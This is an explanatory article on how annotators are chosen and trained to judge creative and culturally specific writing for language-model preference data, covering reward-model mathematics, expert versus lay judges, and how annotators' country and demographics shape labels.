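# Recruiting and training annotators to judge the quality of creative and cultural writing for language models

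## What annotators judge and how models use the judgements

Companies and researchers who build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask people called annotators (also raters or labellers) to read texts and mark which ones are better. They use these judgements to train new models and test finished ones. A machine can often check a sum or a piece of computer code, but there is no correct answer to check a story, a poem, a joke or a text that belongs to one culture against. Whether such a text is original, moving, funny or fitting is a subjective quality judgement, which no fact or test can settle. The choice of annotators and the instructions they follow therefore determine what counts as good writing when a developer trains a model.

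In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert uses the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is the correct answer, but a reader can still prefer one. Training from human feedback relies on judging being easier than writing, since people can often tell which of two texts is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

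### From a story prompt to a reward model

The steps are easiest to follow in a single example. The prompt comes from the 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The task is to write a short story about a young person who works from home, hears a strange rhythmic noise from the flat above late at night, goes up to complain and discovers a poignant reason for the noise. The two stories and the scores below are invented.

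In story A, the neighbour is a widower who practises alone the dance he had been learning with his wife. In story B, she is a seamstress working nights to pay for her son's operation, and after a long talk about how lonely cities are, the two become friends. Both stories are free of errors and follow the prompt. Three annotators score each story from 0 to 3 using the rubric of Ying and colleagues, a written description of each score level. A 3 is for creative work fit to publish, a 2 for competent but predictable work, a 1 for work that follows a rigid formula, and a 0 for text that is off the topic or fundamentally flawed.

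| Annotator | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Ying and colleagues accept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on which text is better, the scores differ by at least one point, and no confounding factor, such as a large difference in length, is present. The invented pair passes, with two votes to one and a difference in means of exactly 1. It becomes a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt with a label for the preferred one. By convention, A is labelled "chosen" and B "rejected". The usual form of training data omits the scores and the judgement of the third annotator, who thought B good enough to publish.

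A response labelled "chosen" is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be bad, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, a story that scores 1 is chosen over one that scores 0.

Developers then train a reward model on thousands of such pairs. A reward model is usually a language model with an altered last step, so that it outputs one number for a text instead of writing more text. The Bradley–Terry model turns two of these scores, rA and rB, into a prediction about people:

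P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Suppose the reward model gives story A a score of 2 and story B a score of 1. The gap is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the predicted chance that A is the preferred story is 1 divided by 1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In the version Bradley and Terry published in 1952, each item has a strength, and A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert's *Lecture 2* derives the formula above from that version by writing each strength as e^r.

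During training, the software computes the probability that the current scores give to the chosen text in each pair, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the untrained model scores B one point above A, the label "A chosen" has a probability of only 27%, and the penalty is 1.31. If it scores A one point above B, the penalty falls to 0.31. The software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty across all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

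The single label "A chosen" omits the third annotator's vote for B, so training treats this two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. If the data kept all three votes, the best fit for this pair alone would be a gap of about 0.69, which gives A a two-in-three chance of being preferred. With the single label, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so the best fit is certainty that A is preferred. In practice, the other pairs limit how far the gap widens, as does the usual practice of going through the data only once.

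*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: a single score captures everything that matters about a text, preferences are never circular, and it makes no difference which annotator judged the text. These assumptions often fail in practice. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation and notes that one number has to reflect tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and even the on-screen interface. If the third annotator likes warm endings, the formula can treat that preference only as noise.

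Once trained, the reward model stands in for the annotators. A developer can have a language model write many stories for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N sampling. The developer can also train the language model further on the winners, or use reinforcement learning to push its writing toward higher scores. (Another family of methods, direct preference optimisation, trains on the pairs themselves and skips the reward model.)

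Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, tested how well such scores pick out stories people like. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and showed the top and bottom stories to 46 crowd workers (people hired online for short tasks). The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a small gap for stories from opposite ends of the ranking.

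### The same labels as a test

Developers can also use pairs kept out of training to test reward models and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to rate or compare texts in place of a person. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen text the higher score, and guessing yields 50%. In the invented example, an LLM judge that picks story B gets the pair wrong, although one of the three annotators would have agreed with it.

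*LitBench* provides 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. Its labels come from votes on a Reddit writing forum, not from annotators asked to compare the two stories in each pair. Reward models trained on these pairs matched the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ying and colleagues found much lower figures on their pairs. Four ordinary reward models, which output a number, averaged 52.7%, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. They suggest that reward models mostly learn to spot errors and have little basis for choosing when neither text has errors. That may be right, but the numbers should be treated with some caution. Two of the four reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. The pairs are also described as "length-matched", but chosen English texts average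 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792.

One model did far better, scoring 81.8% on the English pairs. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and Ying and colleagues attribute its higher score to this. But two other models of the same type scored between 50% and 63%, and LLM judges with reasoning had no consistent advantage over those without. In *LitBench*, training a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

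Training on stories seems to help models judge them. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built a test in which a model must identify the preferred story among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and a much smaller reward model trained on about 100,000 story pairs scored 75.0%. Language models first ranked most of the test stories and people then verified the rankings, so the test partly measures agreement with other models.

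All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the more recent evidence is narrower but supports the same conclusion. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) asked people and one open-source LLM judge to rate 100 stories by people and 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human raters saw no significant difference in creativity between the two groups, but the LLM judge gave every model-written story full marks for creativity. Its creativity ranking of the human-written stories had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human raters' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The study tested only one judge, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also reports that off-the-shelf judges undervalue expert human writing relative to fluent model prose, so a model trained on their judgements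 would learn to write worse.

Even developers who train models without human preference data still use human judgements to evaluate the results. The method in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses no such data for creative writing, but its evaluation includes a comparison in which people preferred the trained model's work to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

A judge model that is more accurate on a test set is not guaranteed to train a better story-writing model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size. But when each kind of judge supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the model with the better peak performance in seven of eight matched settings.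 In one comparison, the model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points on a chess-style rating and then fell to 501, while the one trained with a verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

A model being trained to write keeps producing text unlike anything in the fixed set, and can drift toward whatever its judge overrates. The ratings came from a third model, trained on Reddit votes, so the result reflects that model's standard and perhaps not readers'. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) reached a compatible conclusion on general tasks, that a judge's accuracy on a test set is a good guide for best-of-N sampling, and is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

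### Checkable and subjective quality

Some of what makes a text good or bad can be checked, although these checks don't establish whether a poem as a whole is good. A proofreader can find grammatical errors, and a reference book can confirm a date. A few lines of code can verify that every sentence in a poem starts with the letter g, as another of Lambert's goldfish examples requires. Developers can even build preference pairs for such instructions automatically, by requesting the poem with and without the constraint and labelling the constrained version as chosen.

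Ying and colleagues tried to remove responses with checkable faults before anyone scored them. An automated filter cut about 15% of the raw responses, for grammar that got in the way of understanding, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Some of these checks still involve taste. The prompt about the neighbours, for example, demands a *poignant* truth, so deciding whether a response follows it is partly a matter of taste. Bad grammar did not generally distinguish the losers from the winners in the 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read closely. The winners often had a twist or a good joke, and many losers felt dry.

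When labels are checkable, a project can catch mistakes by comparing them with known answers. According to *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who commission annotation have long mixed in items whose labels they already know, and used the results to retrain annotators, remove weak ones or find faults in the interface. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) states that the answers to such items must be sufficiently certain, and that the items must look like all the others, or annotators could recognise them and make an effort only on those.

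Story quality fails the first condition. If a project planted the invented pair as a known item, with A as the answer, the third annotator would fail, and nobody could tell whether this person had skimmed the stories or preferred B. A story on the wrong topic would catch people who are not reading, but it would not help assess taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions, within a culture and often short of time, and concludes that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

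Inter-annotator agreement is how consistently annotators give the same item the same label. Low agreement can come from carelessness, a vague rubric or a real difference in taste, and the figure alone does not show which. Calibration means getting annotators to use a scale in the same way, through practice and discussion, so that one person's 2 is not another's 3. (The word has a separate meaning when applied to the probabilities a model gives.) In Ying and colleagues' study, annotators practised on 50 examples and discussed their disagreements before starting. Such practice can raise agreement, but some of the rise may come from annotators adopting the trainer's taste.

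A project therefore has to decide first whether it wants judgements from experts or general readers, and from which countries and cultures, since the make-up of the pool can change the labels. Then it has to recruit and screen annotators, write the question and the rubric, add guidance for work from cultures they may not know, and train them. After collecting the judgements, it has to measure agreement, decide how to treat votes like the third annotator's, and document those decisions for whoever trains a model on the data.

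## Choosing between expert and general readers

Trained writers and ordinary readers can compare the same two passages and prefer different ones. A developer who hires only one group may therefore train a reward model to favor prose that the other group dislikes. The most direct evidence comes from a contest in which people and language models imitated famous authors.

### One contest, two kinds of judge

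Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs). The writers produced 150 passages of up to 450 words, three in the style of each of 50 authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Their instructions contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of the new passage's intended content. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, and the team paired each human passage with one model's version.

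The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, though never of their own work. The team hired 516 general readers through the research platform Prolific, all with college degrees and born in the United States or Britain. The team did not reveal which passages came from a model. For each pair, three writers and 19 general readers chose the better-written passage, considering its coherence, fluency and effectiveness. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original and chose the imitation closer to its style. These tasks and a second round with retrained models produced 10,920 judgements, half on quality and half on style.

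The writers disfavored AI writing on both quality (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference) and style (0.16). The general readers favored AI writing on quality (1.82) and had no significant preference on style (1.06).

These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them because the analysis enters every judgement twice, once for each passage in the pair, which squares the ordinary odds. The writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time on quality. Odds of 27 to 73 are 0.37, and 0.37 squared is 0.14, close to the reported ratio. The general readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time. The two groups did have opposite preferences, but the writers' preference for human work was nearer three to one than the "six- to eight-fold" preference that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe.

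| Model that wrote the AI passage | Writers choosing AI on quality | General readers choosing AI on quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, retrained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The gap also depended heavily on the model. The writers rejected GPT-4o's passages four times out of five, while the general readers liked those passages best. The writers split almost evenly on Claude's passages, and the margin of error (33% to 54%) includes an even split. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well AI writes now. They are better evidence of how differently two groups can judge the same text.

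In a reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula, the general readers' 57% preference for the AI passages corresponds to scores about 0.3 higher than those of the human passages, and the writers' 27% corresponds to scores about 1 lower. A developer who trained on the general readers' votes would, on average, push a model toward the kind of prose the writers rejected.

Pooling expert and general readers does not remove the need to choose between them, because the larger group dominates the result. The writers supplied only 450 of the 3,300 quality judgements on prompted models, and the full set favours AI by 53%. The same problem affects the results for individual authors in Chakrabarty and colleagues, where general readers cast 63 of every 72 votes.

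The writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Kappa is a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. For quality, kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. For style, it was 0.58 among the writers and 0.10 among the general readers.

The general readers probably weren't choosing at random, despite a kappa of 0.08. They had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the team excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or had AI write their explanations. Their preference for AI writing, over 2,850 judgements, is also too large to be luck. If every reader slightly favoured the AI writing in every pair but otherwise followed personal taste, the result would be a similar overall preference and a kappa near zero. However, a developer can't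 learn much about a particular pair from a single general reader's vote.

The expert judges had studied in the same kind of programme as the people who wrote the human passages, so some of their preference for those passages may be a preference for the way such programmes teach people to write.

### The reversal after fine-tuning

In the second round, the team fine-tuned 30 versions of GPT-4o, training each one further on the complete works of one living author. Each version wrote one passage, and the team paired it with each of the three human imitations of that author, making 90 pairs.

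The writers now preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 on quality (58% of choices) and 8.16 on style (74%). The general readers' existing preference for the AI passages grew stronger, with odds ratios of 5.42 on quality (70%) and 16.65 on style (80%). Agreement on quality rose to 0.67 among the writers but only to 0.12 among the general readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues say the writers changed their minds because the AI mannerisms disappeared. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the writers tended to reject the passages that Pangram flagged, while the general readers did not. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the writers' choices before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterward.

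The writers' preference for fine-tuned AI on quality is the weakest of these results. It rests on 270 judgements of only 30 AI passages, and the statistical analysis accounts for the same reader judging many pairs but not for the same passage appearing in three pairs. A few unusually good or bad passages could have shifted the 58% considerably. The result on style is much larger and less vulnerable to this problem.

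Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the contest again with 131 general readers (lay judges). Here each pair has one result per group, decided by the majority vote of three writers or five lay judges. With prompted models, writers chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while lay judges chose the AI passage in 56%. With fine-tuned models, both groups favored the AI passage, writers in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%. The abstract describes a consistent lay preference for AI, but the results section reports no clear preference with prompted models, because 56% of 150 pairs is close to an even split.

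The two papers should not count as two independent findings about experts. Both describe 28 writers from the same programmes, the same 50 authors, and the same sets of 150 and 90 pairs. They also report the same ethics approval number and the same kappas for the writers. Majority voting amplifies a preference, which explains the gap between the 73% and 82.7% preference rates for human writing. If three judges vote independently and each favours the human passage 73% of the time, the majority favours it about 82% of the time.

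How far the general readers overlap is less clear. Chakrabarty and Dhillon refer to the other paper's "larger dataset" without stating whether their 131 lay judges are among its 516 readers. The larger sample changed one conclusion. With 131 lay judges, the difference between the groups after fine-tuning could have been due to chance, which suggested that experts and general readers had converged. With 516, general readers still favoured AI by a significantly wider margin than experts did.

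### The reasons each group gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon's main addition is an analysis of why people chose as they did. Lay judges mostly rewarded passages that flowed well, seemed organised or were easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. One objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for long sentences.

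The writers' explanations were longer (126 words on average, against 79) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, and whether an image served the theme. They marked passages down for explaining too much. Sometimes they independently picked out the same detail. For example, two writers faulted an imitation of Annie Ernaux for spelling out a class difference that the characters' behaviour already showed.

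One pair of passages shows how these habits lead to opposite votes. A writer preferred the passage with the more idiosyncratic narrator because its internet slang made the main character believable. A lay judge had to reread that passage and preferred the other, which was clear and used simple language. Both descriptions seem accurate, and the two readers noticed the same quality but disagreed about whether it made the passage better.

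The wording of the question may have encouraged the lay judges' preference. Readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness. The first two describe smooth reading, and none of the three means originality. The lay judge in the example repeated all three words when explaining the choice. A question about surprise or voice might have narrowed the gap between the groups, though nobody has run that comparison with these passages.

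Smooth prose can sway experts too. A few weeks after the contest, Dhillon and Chakrabarty's team interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had chosen AI writing over a fellow writer's. One admitted looking mainly for "just readability" and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another observed that polished writing has an advantage when a reader sees a short piece without context. Several lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, a harm to consider before asking professionals to make blind judgments.

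### Letting experts define quality

Creativity researchers had a method for using expert judgement long before language models. The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique in 1982, and Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, set out the case for it. The technique has three steps:

1. Researchers collect works of one kind, usually made from the same prompt. In one study, students looked at a line drawing of a girl and a boy and wrote a story about them.
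2. Experts in the field rate the creativity of every work, for instance from 1 to 5. Each works alone and sees the works in a different random order. The experts receive no rubric, training or definition of creativity, and they don't explain their ratings. They compare the works with one another, using the whole scale.
3. The researchers calculate how consistent the ratings are. If consistency is high enough, conventionally at least 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the combined ratings become each work's score.

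When researchers use the technique on a new kind of task, the judges should also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, to check that they aren't simply rating well-made work as creative. Amabile's judges distinguished the two when they rated collages. Their creativity ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with technical quality, but 0.81 with novel use of materials.

The method gives judges no rubric because of the theory behind it. Amabile argued that people absorb a field's standards through education and experience, so experts share a largely unspoken sense of what is creative in their field. They can apply this sense without being able to define it, so a definition from the researcher would only get in the way. Baer and McKool compare the method to the awarding of major prizes, where committees ask experts and do not add up points on a checklist. In Baer and McKool's view, no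 measure of a work's creativity is more valid than the collective judgement of experts at the time.

Neither study of the imitation contest followed this method, because the judges had criteria to consider and had to give reasons. Ying and colleagues' project differed from it even more, since it used a rubric and 50 practice examples.

Experts rate each work against the others in the batch, so a modest poem can earn top marks among weak ones, and scores from different batches are not comparable. Baer and McKool suggest adding a few works with trusted ratings to every batch as fixed points. This is less of a problem for preference pairs because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

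### How much experts agree

According to Baer and McKool, expert panels usually reach a consistency between 0.70 and 0.90. This is not strong evidence of shared standards, because the figure applies to the panel's average ratings, and adding judges raises it even if individual judges agree no more closely with each other.

*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes a study of more than 200 poems in which the ratings of 106 college students had a consistency of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for ten expert poets. When the researchers cut the student panel to ten, its consistency fell to 0.53. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates panel size to consistency, gives an estimated correlation of about 0.33 between any two poets and about 0.10 between any two students.

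The poets did share more of a standard than the students, as the theory predicts, but individual poets still disagreed a great deal, so one poet's ratings would be an unreliable basis for labels. A large enough crowd gives a stable ranking, as the 0.94 shows, but that ranking reflects the crowd's taste. Cseh and Jeffries conclude from earlier comparisons that novices' ratings probably do not match experts' closely enough to replace them, and hiring more novices would not change this.

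Their main complaint about the technique is that researchers apply it too inconsistently for its results to be comparable. Panels have ranged from two judges to 134, and rating scales from three points to ten. "Expert" has meant anything from three years of coursework to eight years of professional practice. In one dataset, each judge seems to have made 3,564 ratings, enough to raise doubts about fatigue. The usual statistic also ignores differences in severity, so two judges can appear perfectly consistent when one always scores two points higher.

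Cseh and Jeffries also found that expertise does not always increase agreement. Three novices agreed with one another about fashion illustrations as well as three experts did. In some of Amabile's own studies, artists were no more consistent than other people when they rated collages. Film critics and novices ranked films very similarly, although the critics gave lower marks. For writing, the type of text seems to matter, as novices were closer to experts on short stories than on poems. Judges with intermediate training, such as graduate students, have sometimes been good substitutes for experts on writing tasks.

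Agreement among experts does not show that their standard is good. If expert consensus defines creativity, a panel whose members all learned the same conventions will look both reliable and correct. One writer in the imitation contest told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that American MFA programmes homogenise writing much as AI does, and another said that students arrive having read the same books. All 28 writers lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.41, may partly reflect their similar education. Baer and McKool accept that experts in other times and places may reach different conclusions, but they think this matters little for everyday creative work. Such differences matter more when a model learns one panel's standard and then writes for readers all over the world.

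Narrower questions do not necessarily make experts agree more. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages of about 400 words closely and mark whether selected phrases made sense by themselves, made sense in context and were original. Their kappa for originality was 0.78, which seems to show much better agreement than the 0.41 for whole passages.

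The comparison is misleading, though. Saakyan and colleagues used a version of kappa that treats a 50% match as chance, because standard kappa is unreliable when one label is rare. On this version, a value of 0.78 means that two writers gave the same answer 89% of the time. But the writers marked only about 7% of phrases as original, and two people who each marked a random 7% would match 87% of the time. Most of the agreement is about which phrases were not original, so it is weak evidence that the writers recognised the same phrases as original.

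Noisy individual marks can still give a useful comparison when combined. In a small follow-up by Saakyan and colleagues, four writers read passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, newer models than those in the imitation contest. The odds that a phrase counted as creative (original, and sensible both by itself and in context) were about half as high for either model as for human authors. The follow-up used only five passages from each model, so it is weak evidence that experts still saw a difference in 2025.

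### Poems ranked by where they appeared

Instead of hiring experts, a project can use decisions that experts have already made. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) took 90 poems and treated the venue where each had appeared as the true measure of its quality. The best evaluation by non-experts correlated with this measure at 0.38, while Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, reached 0.87. The model ranked the poems against each other in small random batches, a method adapted from the Consensual Assessment Technique.

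Publication venue has advantages as a standard of quality for poems. The editors who choose the poems know the field, have a professional stake in choosing well, and don't know about the experiment. Researchers can also use their decisions for free. It would be useful to learn that general readers cannot distinguish poems published in a respected magazine from poems published somewhere much less selective.

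But an editor's decision can also depend on reputation, fashion and the needs of a particular issue, and good poems appear in obscure places. The standard is also coarse, because it cannot separate two poems from the same venue. Most importantly, it assumes that editors' taste is the one that should count. A correlation of 0.38 shows that non-experts sort poems differently from editors, but it shows that they judge worse only if one already accepts editors as the authority.

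The model's 0.87 correlation might reflect an ability to judge poetic quality, but a model could also do well by recognising typical features of magazine verse, such as a lack of rhyme, or because some of the poems were in its training data. A model that matches editors may not match other people. In Tutone and colleagues' story study, a different LLM judge matched the human raters poorly. A developer who used a judge like Claude 3 Opus instead of general readers would be replacing their taste with a different one, and could easily miss the change because the correlation is high.

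### Matching the judges to the purpose

The argument for general readers is that they are the people who will use the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their college-educated readers as broadly representative of people who buy books. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones. If most users enjoy easy-to-follow stories more, a developer needs a good reason to overrule them.

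This argument has merit, but paid participants choosing between two short passages are only a rough stand-in for users. People who read for pleasure choose their own books and can stop when they get bored. A smooth style that readers prefer in a 450-word passage might become tiresome over 300 pages, or by the hundredth story from the same chatbot. Neither experts nor general readers could notice that in these experiments. Experts may be better at anticipating it, since they object to clichés and over-explanation, the habits most likely to annoy readers when repeated. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

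Experts cost more than general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid expert writers $75 for every ten quality comparisons and general readers about $15 an hour. At the expert rate, three judgements on each of the 43,827 training pairs in *LitBench* would cost almost $1 million. Experts are affordable for a test set of a few hundred pairs, but rarely for a whole training set.

For a general chatbot that writes birthday poems and bedtime stories, the right judges are people who resemble its users, with enough of them on each item to average out individual taste. For a tool aimed at novelists or publishers, experts are better because they would raise the same objections as its customers. Experts are also better when a developer wants to know why a model's prose is weak, since they can point to the sentence at fault. Testing a claim that a model writes as well as professionals also requires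 expert judges, preferably ones who did not write the competing human texts. The Consensual Assessment Technique is suited to ranking a batch of stories by creativity without imposing a definition, provided the panel has several experts from different backgrounds.

Many projects have more than one of these aims. A reasonable compromise is to train on general readers' votes and keep a smaller set of expert judgements for testing. The developer can then see whether the model is winning general readers' votes by becoming more clichéd. This works only if the two sets of labels stay separate. In the imitation contest, one combined figure would have shown a slight preference for AI and hidden that trained writers chose the human passage almost three times out of four.

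## How annotators' country, culture and other traits change the data

An annotator's country, age, gender, education, religion and politics may affect which text they prefer, as expertise does. Most of the evidence on these traits comes from judgements of values and safety, and little comes from judgements of writing.

### How the mix of annotators reaches the model

Suppose an annotator pool contains two groups with different tastes in stories. Members of group P prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and members of group Q prefer A 20% of the time. If P supplies 60% of the votes, A's overall share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the corresponding score gap between A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or +0.49. If P supplies only 30% of the votes, A's share falls to 41% and the gap becomes −0.36. The reward model then gives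 B the higher score, even though neither group's preferences have changed.

| P's share of the votes | Votes for A | Score gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |
| 60% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 43% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 |

A project could cross the 43% threshold by accident, for example by opening a task when most of one group is asleep. These are shares of votes, not people, so ten busy annotators can outweigh fifty occasional ones. If P cast 60% of the votes, keeping only the majority verdict of three annotators would raise A's share of the labels from 62% to 68% and the gap to 0.74.

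The learned gap also matches neither group. With 60% P, the model prefers A mildly, while P prefers A strongly and Q prefers B strongly. A developer who always serves the highest-scoring response then serves A to everyone, including the members of Q, who would have picked B four times out of five. (Some reward models keep groups apart instead of averaging them.)

The 70-point difference between P and Q is invented, and the differences that researchers have measured between real groups are mostly much smaller.

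### Differences over values and safety

The largest study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each sample to the country's adults by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, such as for story ideas or a funny wedding toast, and chose among four short replies to each.

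One of the four replies was a language model's ordinary one. For most requests, the other three varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from religious and traditional values to secular ones, and the other from prioritizing economic and physical security to prioritizing self-expression. A person's score on a dimension was the average score of the replies they chose.

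The scores varied widely within every country but were similar across countries. This is surprising because the two dimensions come from earlier research, where they explained differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that requests for travel tips bring out national differences less than questions about God or abortion do.

That explanation is plausible, but the analysis probably exaggerates the spread within countries and may understate the differences between them. Each participant saw only about seven requests on each dimension, and the main analysis drops every case where they chose the model's ordinary reply. This leaves perhaps three to five choices per person per dimension, so some of the spread is chance. The exclusion also removes the clearest national difference in the survey. Americans chose the ordinary reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, French participants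 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%.

Values may explain part of that difference, because the ordinary replies leaned towards secularism and self-expression. Translation may explain another part, because half of the Indian participants read the replies in Hindi, which professional translators had produced from English originals. Whatever the cause, a developer who hired only in India would collect far more votes against this model's ordinary replies than one who hired only in the United States.

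Annotators can express such differences only if the texts they judge differ. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four replies to requests. When they used the usual method of sampling the same model repeatedly, only 15% of the sets contained a reply with traditional values. When they asked for four replies representing diverse values, 60% did.

The researchers then trained models on both the usual sets of replies and the varied ones, using an LLM judge in place of annotators who hold a particular value. Fine-tuning on the usual replies barely moved the models towards that value. After fine-tuning on the varied replies, the models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same should hold for fiction. If a project recruits readers in five countries but shows them four stories with the same ending, its data will reveal little about which endings they like.

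Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The team balanced age, gender and ethnicity only within a subset of 2,215 annotators, so a developer who trains on the whole dataset also uses judgments from 1,388 people whom the team did not balance on these traits.

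*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers, born in 75 countries, held with 21 models in late 2023. The workers also scored the models' replies. Many conversations were about values or controversies because the instructions asked for them. The ranking of the models changed with the participants' region. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from any 100 people are noisy, so a shift of a few places in one region is weak evidence of a regional taste.

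Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of 100 Americans, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how highly other people rated that model. All-male groups tended to pick models that the full American sample liked less than the models mixed groups picked. The models picked by all-white groups suited the population as a whole but suited people who were not white less well, and the overall average hid this harm. Even the most popular model was a person's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

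Datasets that link each rating to a detailed profile of the rater are still scarce, so *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of fitting models to individual users, went back to PRISM.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a Google-led project, is the main early resource on safety. It has two parts. In one, raters in India and the United States each judged some of 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. In the other, which is more controlled, 104 Americans each judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from differences in what they read. In this second part, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. The majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the majority did not.

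Looking at one trait at a time can hide differences that appear when traits are combined. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) modelled safety ratings and found no clear effect of gender alone, and little effect of race or ethnicity alone. Yet women reported fewer safety risks than men among Asian raters, and more among White and South Asian raters. Opposite effects like these can cancel out when averaged. But combining traits also makes groups small. Splitting 104 people by five racial groups and two genders leaves about ten per group on average, so two or three unusual raters can produce an apparent group difference.

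Some tasks show no group differences. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read short scenarios and chose the better of two actions, with ten raters per scenario. Raters chose actions that expressed a given trait at consistent rates across every demographic group the researchers recorded.

The clearest evidence on education and religion comes from research on which people existing models resemble. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' answers with responses to a European social survey and found that the models were closer to people with more education. The widest gap was by religion, with 0.051 points on the study's alignment score separating Protestants from Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Because these are survey answers rather than annotations, they show only where a skewed annotator pool might reinforce a leaning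 that models already have.

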